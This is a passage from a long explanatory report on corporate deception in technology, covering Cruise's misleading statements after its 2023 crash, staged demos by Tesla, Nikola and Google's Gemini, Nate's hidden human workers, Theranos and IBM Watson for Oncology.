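Cruise's dealings with the press are the easiest to judge. Its first statement, issued at 12:53 a.m., left out the dragging, apparently because the people who wrote it didn't know. Senior leaders knew by 7 a.m. and decided not to correct the statement. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, and several outlets published the claim. Cruise removed the line from its script only on 13 October, after an employee queried it with a lawyer. Its head of communications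 argued that the company owed the press nothing. Companies can usually decline to answer reporters, but Cruise kept making a false statement after senior members of its communications team knew it was false.

The briefings for regulators are harder to judge. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's staff chose the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". They sent it to the agency less than three hours after the meeting ended, and that afternoon they answered the city officials' questions. Both actions make it unlikely that the team was determined to hide the dragging.

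But Cruise's staff knew what officials might have missed. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, the video cut out before that movement, and nobody described it. When an NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, Wood said yes. Prosecutors later found that the car had not detected the woman underneath it. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car had moved after rolling over the woman. Other employees remembered hearing a colleague say that Cruise was lucky the DMV hadn't asked. Whatever Cruise had planned that morning, by noon its staff had good reason to think that the officials did not understand what had happened, and the staff did not call them back to explain.

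Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and a bad connection can't explain that omission. NHTSA had asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and Fenrick, who did know, approved it. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, meaning only her condition, and the paralegal reported that nothing had changed. Cruise first described the dragging in the third report, after GM pressed it to and despite the doubts of one of Cruise's lawyers.

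Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they were working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Cruise had already made mass redundancies when the lawyers learned that two remote assistance operators might have seen the crash, and neither operator gave an interview.

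NHTSA was more critical of the written reports. Its *Consent Order* (2024) asserts that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports and omitted it. Cruise's own review led it to add missing details to four reports on other, minor crashes, which suggests that its reporting problems extended beyond this crash.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted more than its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had found. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge rested on the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel had concentrated on the briefings, so the two conclusions partly concern different things. They still conflict, because the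 law firm had found no proven intent to mislead regulators at all. A company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial, and no court tested the evidence. But Cruise's admission of intent makes it hard to attribute the omission from the written report to poor communication alone. Neither the charge nor the settlement with NHTSA amounted to a finding of fraud.

### The price

Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 and later settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

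NHTSA also required regular reports on how many miles Cruise's cars drove in each postal district, whether a safety operator was present, which traffic laws the cars broke and what benchmarks the company used to decide whether to expand. The agency could have learned far more from these reports than from miles per disengagement, because it could have compared the cars' performance with where and how they were driving.

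Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million. The company halted driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt left, as did most of the executives who had handled the response. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since buying the company in 2016. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, not the crash. By then Cruise had gone more than a year without a driverless service, while Waymo had kept adding passengers.

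## Staged and edited demonstrations: Tesla, Nikola and Google Gemini

Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before its car dragged a woman along the street. Tesla, the truck-maker Nikola and Google instead each released a video that made an unfinished technology look more capable than it was. US prosecutors allege that the founder of the shopping app Nate similarly misled investors by having people secretly do the software's work while the investors tried the app.

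### Tesla's drive to Palo Alto

Tesla's nearly four-minute video from October 2016 shows a car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a car park while the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel (Carpenter, 2023, *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*). In the opening caption, Tesla wrote that he was there only "for legal reasons" and that "the car is driving itself". Musk promoted the video on Twitter as showing "no human input at all".

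Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, was an engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016. He gave the fullest account of the filming in July 2022, when he testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, Elluswamy said that the car used a 3D map to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. When a lawyer asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy said it did not.

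Tesla's disengagement report to California suggests how often the software needed help. *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* (Stumpf, 2023) found that Tesla reported 550 autonomous miles for 2016, 530 of them in October in the days before the video's release. Drivers took over about every 2.94 miles during those days. If the route was ten miles long and the takeovers came at random, the car would complete it unaided about once in 30 attempts. Tesla could fit 53 attempts into 530 miles, so it could expect one or two clean runs. The real odds may have been better, because engineers can fix the trouble spots on a route they drive repeatedly. But a viewer who saw one clean run couldn't tell how many attempts it had taken.

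Elluswamy testified that Musk had asked for the demonstration. Stumpf relayed a Bloomberg report that Musk also oversaw the production, including the caption, and asked engineers to hard-code some features that Tesla meant to add to production cars later. Musk reportedly told staff that Tesla would present the video as showing what the car would be able to do, not what it could already do. But both the caption and his tweet were in the present tense.

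Elluswamy similarly defended the video by saying its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Companies often show prototypes, and this misleads nobody if they label them as prototypes. Tesla did not mention the map, the takeovers or the fence. Elsewhere, it warned customers to keep their hands on the wheel, and its website said that Autopilot's features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". But viewers could easily reconcile those warnings with the video, because its caption had said the driver was there only for legal reasons.

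The New York Times reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. Elluswamy confirmed both under oath the next year, but the public didn't learn of his testimony until January 2023, more than six years after the video came out. By then the Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation into Tesla's self-driving claims. The testimony establishes that Tesla staged the drive, but it is not a finding of fraud. California's ruling against Tesla in December 2025 concerned the names of its software, not this video.

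### Nikola's truck on a hill

Nikola, which Trevor Milton founded in 2014 to make hydrogen and electric trucks, released a video of its Nikola One moving down a highway. Unlike the Tesla in the other video, the truck could not drive under its own power. Reinhard and Schaffer (2025), in *Trump’s pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims*, quote the Facebook post that accompanied the Nikola video: "Behold, the 1,000 HP, zero emission Nikola semi-truck in motion".

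Nikola's video showed its truck rolling down a hill after being towed to the top, but left viewers to assume that the truck's own motors were driving it. The truck produced no emissions as it rolled, but it could not have produced the claimed 1,000 horsepower. It lacked key parts and had never worked, according to the indictment that prosecutors later brought against Milton. Liejo Supoto, a used-car dealer in Salt Lake City, found the video "very convincing" and bought $100,000 of Nikola stock.

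Nikola went public in June 2020 by merging with a listed shell company. Its value peaked at more than $34 billion, above Ford's, although it had never made a vehicle for sale (Hetzner, 2021, *EV truckmaker Nikola pays $125 million to settle SEC investor fraud case*). On 8 September General Motors announced it would take a $2 billion stake. Two days later Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), published a report that described the hill. Milton soon resigned. By December 2021 the company was worth about $3.8 billion.

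That month Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle fraud charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying them. The case covered much more than the video. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a client briefing by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that had investigated Cruise, the SEC also objected to Milton's tweets and media appearances, which gave investors the false impression that Nikola had reached important technical and production milestones.

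In 2022 a jury convicted Milton of securities and wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that he was an enthusiastic promoter who never meant to deceive anyone. Prosecutors countered with many claims he had made besides the video. Milton had said that Nikola built its Badger pickup from the ground up, when it was based on another carmaker's truck. He had also said that Nikola was producing cheap hydrogen and held billions of dollars in orders. The verdict therefore doesn't show that a jury would have convicted him over the video alone.

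In 2023 the judge sentenced Milton to four years in prison and ordered him to forfeit a ranch in Utah. Milton remained free while he appealed. Prosecutors wanted him to pay investors $660 million in restitution. The judge doubted the defence's argument that Milton owed nothing, but had not set an amount when President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025. The pardon ended the claim for restitution and let Milton keep the ranch. The SEC then dropped its separate case against him.

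Nikola's investors now have to rely on civil lawsuits and the company's settlement. By December 2025, the SEC had collected $48.8 million of that settlement, about 7% of what prosecutors sought from Milton. The SEC may struggle to collect the rest because Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 (Ott, 2025, *Trump’s pardon of disgraced Nikola founder Trevor Milton*).

A jury considered the evidence against Milton and found him guilty. He says that the pardon and the end of the SEC case "demonstrate no laws were broken or violated", but a president can pardon someone without considering the evidence. Milton and his wife had given more than $2.5 million in support of Trump's 2024 campaign. He denies that anyone promised him anything in return.

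### Google's conversation with Gemini

Google published a video of its new AI model, Gemini, in December 2023. It appeared to show a person talking to the model while drawing a duck, shuffling cups and pointing at a map. Gemini seemed to watch, listen and answer aloud without delay.

Google's staff had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed their questions. The table draws on the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* and on *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a Google blog post about the prompts.

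| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini recognised the material after the person squeezed the duck and mentioned the squeak | Showed Gemini a still image, then typed that the duck squeaked when squeezed |
| Cups and ball | Gemini followed the ball as the cups moved | Typed where the ball was, worked through two example swaps, then showed stills of a third |
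| World map | Gemini invented a guessing game | Typed the rules and gave examples of a wrong guess and a right one |

The typed prompts also made the tasks easier. In the cup game, Chen wrote out the ball's position after each example swap, in the form "ball, empty, empty", and Gemini continued the pattern. This is much easier than following a ball through video, because a person has already picked out the frames that matter and shown how to record them. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes failed when he swapped two empty cups. When he showed Gemini a picture of a fist, it described someone knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors only after he showed it all three hand shapes together and hinted that they were part of a game.

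Google disclosed some of the editing in the video's description, which The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) quotes: "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". The description left out the fact that Gemini had neither heard a voice nor watched a video. Google wasn't keeping its method secret, because Chen's post, published at the same time as the video, revealed the stills and typed prompts. But the post was a tutorial for developers, and probably only a small share of the video's audience read it.

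Bloomberg Opinion pointed out the difference within days, and Google confirmed it. A Google spokesperson said the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini". *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quoted Hsiao, who ran Google's chatbot, calling the video "completely real". Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said it illustrated what products built with the model "could look like".

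Google's reply mostly failed to address its critics' objection, which was that it had invented the live conversation, not Gemini's answers. The map game also raises doubts about whether the prompts were real. In the video, the person asks Gemini to come up with a game, but in the prompt that Chen published, the staff had already chosen it. Google may have used both prompts, but if it used only Chen's, Gemini never received the request spoken in the video.

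Some of Google's own employees mocked the video, and one complained that it made impressive results look too easy to achieve. Vinyals answered the critics by posting a demonstration with images and typed prompts, which The Decoder took as evidence that Gemini had the underlying abilities. His demonstration did not show Gemini handling live video and speech, which no version of the product could do in December 2023. Google let developers stream live video and speech to a Gemini model in December 2024 and began adding live camera conversations to its phone app in spring 2025. Although the video was a poor guide to what Gemini could do at the time, it gave a fair idea of where the technology was heading.

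### The workers behind Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app offered to buy a product from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to choose the size, enter the address and pay. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he raised more than $42 million from investors by claiming that the AI worked when it did not. Saniger also faces criminal charges, which he denies, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

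In February 2020 a prospective investor asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. He excluded failed credit cards and out-of-stock items, which made the figures sound carefully measured. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, as Nate closed a second funding round worth about $34 million, an employee told Saniger the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

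Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly placed the orders. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reported that Nate opened a second call centre in Romania when a storm hit the Philippines in October 2021. Cruise's remote staff had helped its cars 2–4% of the time, but Nate's contractors allegedly did nearly the whole job. Nate would therefore have needed more workers as its orders grew.

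Trying the app also failed to reveal the alleged deception. One investor's employee made a purchase that appeared to succeed. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete their orders promptly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees that the figures were a trade secret.

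Nate did begin to automate many of its orders in autumn 2021, but it used bots, which are simpler programs that work only on the websites they have been set up for. Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use bots. In June 2022 the news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. The company failed to complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

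The SEC and federal prosecutors brought parallel cases against Saniger in April 2025. The indictment charges him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty, and his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims*, 2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as at an early stage, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. Earlier defendants in cases over claims about AI settled or pleaded guilty, so the firm expects this to be the first such case to test the government's theories in court.

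### Four ways to improve a demonstration

These demonstrations relied on four techniques, often in combination. Each leads viewers to overestimate something different, so each needs a different correction.

| Technique | What viewers overestimate | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best take | Reliability | How many attempts failed |
| Cutting time | Speed | How long the system really took |
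| Hiding human help | Autonomy | What people did before and during the demonstration |
| Showing an ability that does not exist | Whether the technology works at all | What happens in a test that the firm does not control |

Choosing the best take is the hardest technique to spot, because every frame can be genuine. A firm can also choose which test scores to report. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model's best score on MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, with a score OpenAI's GPT-4 had achieved with a simpler prompting method. The Decoder noted that Gemini scored below GPT-4 when both used the simpler method.

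Cutting delays from a demonstration video does little harm when the task can wait, such as drafting a report overnight. It does much more harm when the task is conversation or driving, where a correct answer may be useless if it comes ten seconds late. Google disclosed that it had shortened the delays in its video, but the disclosure may have made the video more misleading, since viewers who read it could reasonably assume that it listed every edit.

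Human help ranges from a hint to doing the entire job. Tesla's map and Google's worked examples made a task easier for software that could do part of it. Nate's contractors allegedly replaced software that could not do the task at all. Hidden help of that kind shows an ability that does not exist. To tell these cases apart, an outsider has to see what the system can do without help. Tesla's car would still have driven, with a takeover every few miles, and Gemini could still answer typed questions about pictures, but Nikola's truck would not have moved.

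An outsider can remove the firm's help from a demonstration only if the firm doesn't know it is being tested. The investor's employee who tried Nate's app could have learned more by placing dozens of orders from an account Nate wouldn't recognise. Even then, contractors might have completed every purchase, so the employee would also have needed to time the orders. Saniger had told another investor that an average order took ten seconds, and the SEC alleges that the manual work took much longer.

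## Theranos and the use of trade secrecy

Nate allegedly had people do the work that investors credited to its software. Theranos, a Silicon Valley blood-testing company, used other manufacturers' machines to do what it said its own device could do, and sent the results to patients. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 after leaving college, and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani joined as president in 2009. Theranos raised $945 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion (Duffy and Gold, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*). For years, it responded to questions about its technology by saying the answers were trade secrets, which was true of some of them. In 2022, separate juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

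### What the device could do

An ordinary laboratory fills tubes with blood from a vein and runs them through large machines, each suited to certain kinds of test. Theranos said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops from a fingertip, using its own portable analyser. According to the SEC's (2018) complaint against Holmes, she told the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2010 that the analyser could perform about 90% of the tests that a large central laboratory could. *A review of microsampling techniques and their social impact* called it unrealistic, even in 2018, to run that many tests on a few drops of blood.

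The Edison was the only device of its own that Theranos used on patients. It could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance such as a hormone, and it handled one sample at a time. Holmes hoped that a newer device, the miniLab, would combine several methods, but it was not ready when Walgreens began offering the service in September 2013. At its peak the Edison ran 12 of the more than 200 tests on Theranos's menu. Staff ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers they had modified to accept finger-prick samples. They ran the remaining hundred or more on standard equipment or sent them to other laboratories.

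The commercial analysers normally needed more blood than a fingertip provides, so Theranos's staff diluted the samples and scaled the results back up. Suppose a machine measures potassium to within 0.1 units and a patient's true level is 4.0. Undiluted blood gives a reading between 3.9 and 4.1. If staff dilute the sample fivefold, its true level is 0.8 and the reading falls between 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying by five gives a result between 3.5 and 4.5, so the possible error is five times as large. The result could be even less accurate if the diluted sample fell below the range the manufacturer designed the machine to measure. The contents of burst red blood cells can also distort the result, and Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director at Theranos, testified that these cells burst more often in finger-prick samples than in blood from a vein.

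Before testing patients' blood on the Edison, laboratory staff ran a sample with a known concentration to check that the device gave the right answer. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion, recounts testimony by Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, that about one check in four failed. Staff switched to another device when one failed, but Cheung doubted that this solved the problem. When so many checks fail, a device that passes may have done so only by chance.

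### What secrecy protected and what it hid

A larger laboratory company could have copied a working Theranos design. At her trial, Holmes defended her silence about the modified commercial analysers by saying that the modifications were also a trade secret. But she could have told investors that Theranos used modified machines without describing the modifications, and the hundred or more tests run on standard equipment or at other laboratories involved no invention to protect.

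John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how the company had employees and visitors sign confidentiality agreements. Most technology companies use such agreements to stop departing engineers from taking designs to competitors. At Theranos, they also discouraged laboratory staff from telling outsiders that the company's blood-testing device, the Edison, kept failing quality checks.

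Theranos also kept its teams apart. This limits how much any one person can take to a rival, but it made it harder for employees to learn whether a problem in their own work was part of a larger failure. Holmes and Balwani had the fullest view. When laboratory staff told them the results were unreliable, they dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device.

Business partners had more power to demand evidence. In 2010 a laboratory consultant working for Walgreens asked to see Theranos's laboratory and to compare its results with a hospital's. According to Carreyrou, Theranos refused both requests. Keeping the consultant out may have protected trade secrets, but it also hid that the miniLab was unfinished.

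Holmes let Walgreens executives visit Theranos in the summer of 2013, but according to the SEC, she first had staff fill a room in the clinical laboratory with miniLabs, which were fit only for research. Staff took the executives' blood in a demonstration room that held Theranos devices, then ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines without telling them. Other important guests, including investors, watched a device run a "null protocol", which did not test their blood. Walgreens later agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee early. The SEC says Walgreens would not have agreed if it had known which machines did most of the testing.

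Theranos also published no peer-reviewed comparison of its tests with ordinary ones. Start-ups have some reason not to publish, because it takes time and can help competitors. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of health start-ups that analyse people's voices, cites research finding that publication has no effect on a company's valuation. But Theranos could have compared accuracy without revealing its design, by taking two samples from each of several hundred patients, sending one to an independent laboratory and publishing both sets of results. Its staff did run the same tests on Theranos devices and commercial machines. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that the results differed enough to make him question the device's accuracy.

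A gap in regulation let Theranos sell tests that no regulator had assessed for accuracy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic devices that companies sell to laboratories, but it had long chosen not to review most tests that a laboratory develops and uses itself. That policy helps hospitals develop tests for rare diseases without a long approval process. In 2011 Walgreens warned Theranos that putting miniLabs in shops might require FDA approval. The companies then agreed to send samples to Theranos's own laboratories until Theranos had approval. *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud* (Brennan, 2018) reports that Holmes told investors the tests needed no FDA approval, although the agency had told her otherwise in 2013 and 2014.

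Laboratories that develop their own tests still have to pass proficiency testing, a neutral check on the quality of their results. Theranos ran its proficiency tests on commercial machines but tested patients' samples on its own devices, so its scores did not measure the accuracy of those devices.

Courts protect trade secrets, and a firm may need to threaten a former employee who is about to give a design to a competitor. But Theranos used lawyers to threaten people who asked whether its tests worked or said they didn't, including Tyler Shultz, a former employee who had spoken to Carreyrou.

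### The missing number

Roger Parloff, a journalist at Fortune, came close to finding the gap in 2014. He had heard that some Walgreens customers had blood drawn from a vein, and he asked Holmes why. She said it helped Theranos handle the volume of samples. In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) recalled that when he asked how, he was told the question was "getting into the realm of trade secret". His cover story that June said Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe. He later decided that Holmes had intentionally misled him without quite lying, and that he should have published her evasive answers.

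In October 2015 Carreyrou reported that Theranos had been running only about 15 tests on its own technology at the end of 2014. Theranos first denied this without giving a number, again citing trade secrets. A week later it said that it had been running more than 80 tests by finger-prick, all but "a few" of them with "proprietary technologies". According to the SEC, the Edison and the modified commercial analysers together ran only 62 to 72 tests, so Theranos must have been counting the modified machines as its own technology. Parloff then asked how many tests Theranos had been running by finger-prick when his story came out. A spokesperson admitted that it was fewer than 200 but would not give the number.

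A rival could not have used that number to build an Edison. The rival might have learned how far behind Theranos was, which would have hurt Theranos commercially, but Theranos had already given the public a much higher figure.

### Ioannidis and "stealth research"

In February 2015, eight months before Carreyrou's first article, John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, criticised Theranos's lack of peer-reviewed research. His paper *Stealth research* used that term for medical innovation that companies promote outside the peer-reviewed literature. Newspapers and business magazines had covered Theranos widely, but when he searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, on 5 January, he found only two papers with authors from the company, both on unrelated subjects.

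Ioannidis complained that he had no data for judging Theranos's tests. He did not claim that they were inaccurate. He wrote that stealth research creates "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted", because outsiders cannot tell a brilliant idea from corporate publicity.

Theranos's lawyer asked Ioannidis for a retraction, according to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research*. The company also suggested that he write a paper with Holmes arguing that FDA clearance was the best possible evidence for a blood test. FDA review can protect a company's secrets better than journal publication because the agency's reviewers can examine confidential data. But the offer did not answer his objection. As late as September 2015, the FDA had cleared only one Theranos test, so nearly all of the company's tests had yet to meet the standard it was proposing.

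### What the inspectors found

Federal inspectors had access to Theranos that its partners and journalists lacked. In September 2015, after an FDA inspection, an official considered the "nanotainer", the tiny tube in which Theranos collected finger-prick blood, an uncleared medical device. Theranos stopped using its own methods for every test except, at most, the one the FDA had cleared. It did not tell the public, who found out a month later.

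The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood-testing laboratories, sent inspectors unannounced late that year. They found quality-control failures on both the Edison and the modified commercial machines and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

Holmes hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond. Das reviewed the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and found that every test the laboratory had reported from the Edison might have affected patients. When he told Holmes that the devices had apparently never worked, she blamed the laboratory's procedures. *Update on Theranos* (Peng, 2016), citing news coverage, reports that Theranos voided two years of Edison results and sent out tens of thousands of corrected reports. One doctor had sent a patient to the emergency room because of an abnormal result that the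 corrected report showed as normal. In July 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

Holmes's explanation was possible, since a badly run laboratory can get poor results from a good device. A published comparison in an independent laboratory could have shown years earlier whether the device was at fault.

### The fraud cases

In March 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million through fraud. The table combines the SEC's main allegations with evidence from the later criminal trials.

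| What investors heard | What the SEC or trial witnesses said |
|---|---|
| Theranos's analyser could run a full range of tests on finger-prick blood | It ran about 12, and commercial machines did most of the work |
| The US military used the device on the battlefield and in medical helicopters | The military never deployed it |
| Theranos would earn more than $100 million in 2014 | It earned a little more than $100,000 |
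| Drug companies had validated the technology | Holmes had put their logos on favourable reports without permission |

The claims about the military and about what the device could already do were statements of present fact. The revenue figure was a forecast, but the safe harbour for forecasts does not cover private companies like Theranos. In the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), one official said that innovators must tell investors "what their technology can do today". Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She paid $500,000, gave up voting control of Theranos and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

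Prosecutors brought criminal charges that June. Holmes and Balwani had separate trials, and the juries reached different verdicts.

| Charge | Holmes, January 2022 | Balwani, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors who bought in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors who bought in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
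| Fraud on patients (four counts) | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped the fourth | Guilty |

The jury acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients, but it did not find that the tests worked. One patient testified that Theranos had wrongly told her she had HIV. But prosecutors had to connect Holmes to a scheme to deceive patients, and Balwani oversaw the laboratory. The evidence tied him to sending out inaccurate results and buying advertisements. Holmes had dealt with investors herself, and prosecutors played a recording of her telling them about work for special operations forces.

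The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million to investors, Walgreens and the grocery chain Safeway. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, the sentences and the repayment order. It agreed with Holmes that Das had given expert opinions without the scrutiny that courts require for expert evidence. But it found the error harmless, partly because other employees had described the same problems and partly because Holmes had also misled investors about revenue and military contracts, which could have made her guilty even if the Edison had worked perfectly.

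The court amended its opinion in December 2025 without changing the outcome. Field (2026) reported in October 2026, in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, that the US Supreme Court had declined to hear Balwani's appeal. Holmes asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, and the Justice Department listed the request as pending in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Theranos Founder Holmes Asks Trump to Commute Prison Sentence* (2026). In March the trial judge cut her sentence to 123 months after a retroactive change to the federal sentencing guidelines. He wrote that the reduction "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes". She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 and to complete her sentence on 22 February 2030, according to the Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house* (2026).

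### Was Theranos an outlier?

Investors who know medicine might object that Theranos fooled only people who don't, and the list of its backers gives this some support. *Sorry you asked?*, a study of the legal battles over gene patents, reports that Theranos tried repeatedly to raise money from venture capital firms but got relatively little, and that the large drug and biotechnology companies mostly stayed away. The venture capitalists who did invest included Tim Draper, Donald Lucas and Dixon Doll. Most of the investors were wealthy individuals, such as the media owner Rupert Murdoch and Betsy DeVos, later the US education secretary.

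Some of those who declined had made basic checks that required no access to trade secrets. Carreyrou reports that partners at MedVenture Associates, a firm specialising in medical technology, asked Holmes how her early design would work, and that she couldn't answer. Google's venture fund sent an employee to take a Theranos test at Walgreens, who found that a finger-prick was not enough. The drug company Pfizer, a potential partner, put technical questions to Theranos in 2008. Its representative testified that the answers were evasive, and the two companies had no meaningful business afterwards.

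Other investors asked fewer questions. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investment, testified that her office avoided checking too much because it feared that Holmes would withdraw the invitation to invest. Specialists could also be misled. Brian Grossman, who ran a healthcare fund, invested in 2014 after Holmes and Balwani told him that Theranos had earned $200 million from the Defense Department. Some investors believed that experts had already done the checking because the reports they received carried the drug companies' logos.

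In Grossman and Milgrom's theory, buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news and the price falls. The specialists who declined to invest in Theranos reacted in roughly that way. But shares in a private company have no public price for sceptics to push down, and Theranos needed only enough believers to fill each funding round. Its secrecy put off the investors most likely to find the problem and left it with those willing to buy without an answer.

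Theranos lied to an unusual degree, but other highly valued healthcare start-ups also published little. *Stealth research* (Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis, 2019) examined those worth at least $1 billion. MedCity News (2019) reported that only 34 of the 425 papers these companies had published were highly cited. Citations are a crude measure of evidence, and a company that publishes little may still have a product that works. Other companies publish because it helps them sell. *Metabolic profiling*, a review of technologies that measure many small molecules in blood at once, found that many firms in that field had made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy, even though companies owned the rights to most of the technology.

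## IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM and its customers published many studies of Watson for Oncology, software that recommends cancer treatments, whereas Theranos published almost nothing about the accuracy of its blood tests. But nearly all the Watson studies measured how often the software agreed with doctors, not whether patients did better. The product was real, and by 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals using it, but IBM's executives and sales staff described something much more advanced than what those hospitals had bought.

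### From a quiz show to cancer care

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which tested its ability to interpret questions in ordinary language. IBM then began using the technology and the brand in medicine. In 2012 it signed agreements with two leading US cancer hospitals, MD Anderson in Houston and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, to build two separate systems for advising doctors.

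In 2013 IBM announced "a new era of computing" and led Forbes to believe that doctors would use Watson with patients within months, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2015 an IBM manager described to the Washington Post a "collective intelligence model between machine and man". One sales representative said the software could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

IBM badly needed a new business. By 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 consecutive quarters, and it valued the healthcare market at $200 billion over the next several years. Both figures come from an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

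Watson's performance on the quiz show Jeopardy! was a poor guide to how hard medicine would be. Quiz questions have known answers, so engineers could count how many Watson got right. But nobody can look up which treatment would have worked best for a particular cancer patient, because the patient receives only one of them.

### What the software learned

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in patients' details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The software matched each patient against training cases for which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had chosen treatments. It listed treatment options in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It also searched medical journals for supporting articles, but these did not determine the recommendations.

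This separation could lead Watson to cite studies that did not match the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. In support, it cited a study of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes.

Watson for Oncology learned from its trainers' treatment preferences rather than from patients' outcomes. Suppose 60 of 100 patients survived for five years on one drug, and 70 of 100 very similar patients did on another. A system trained on outcomes would rank the second drug higher, but Watson for Oncology would rank the first higher if its trainers preferred it.

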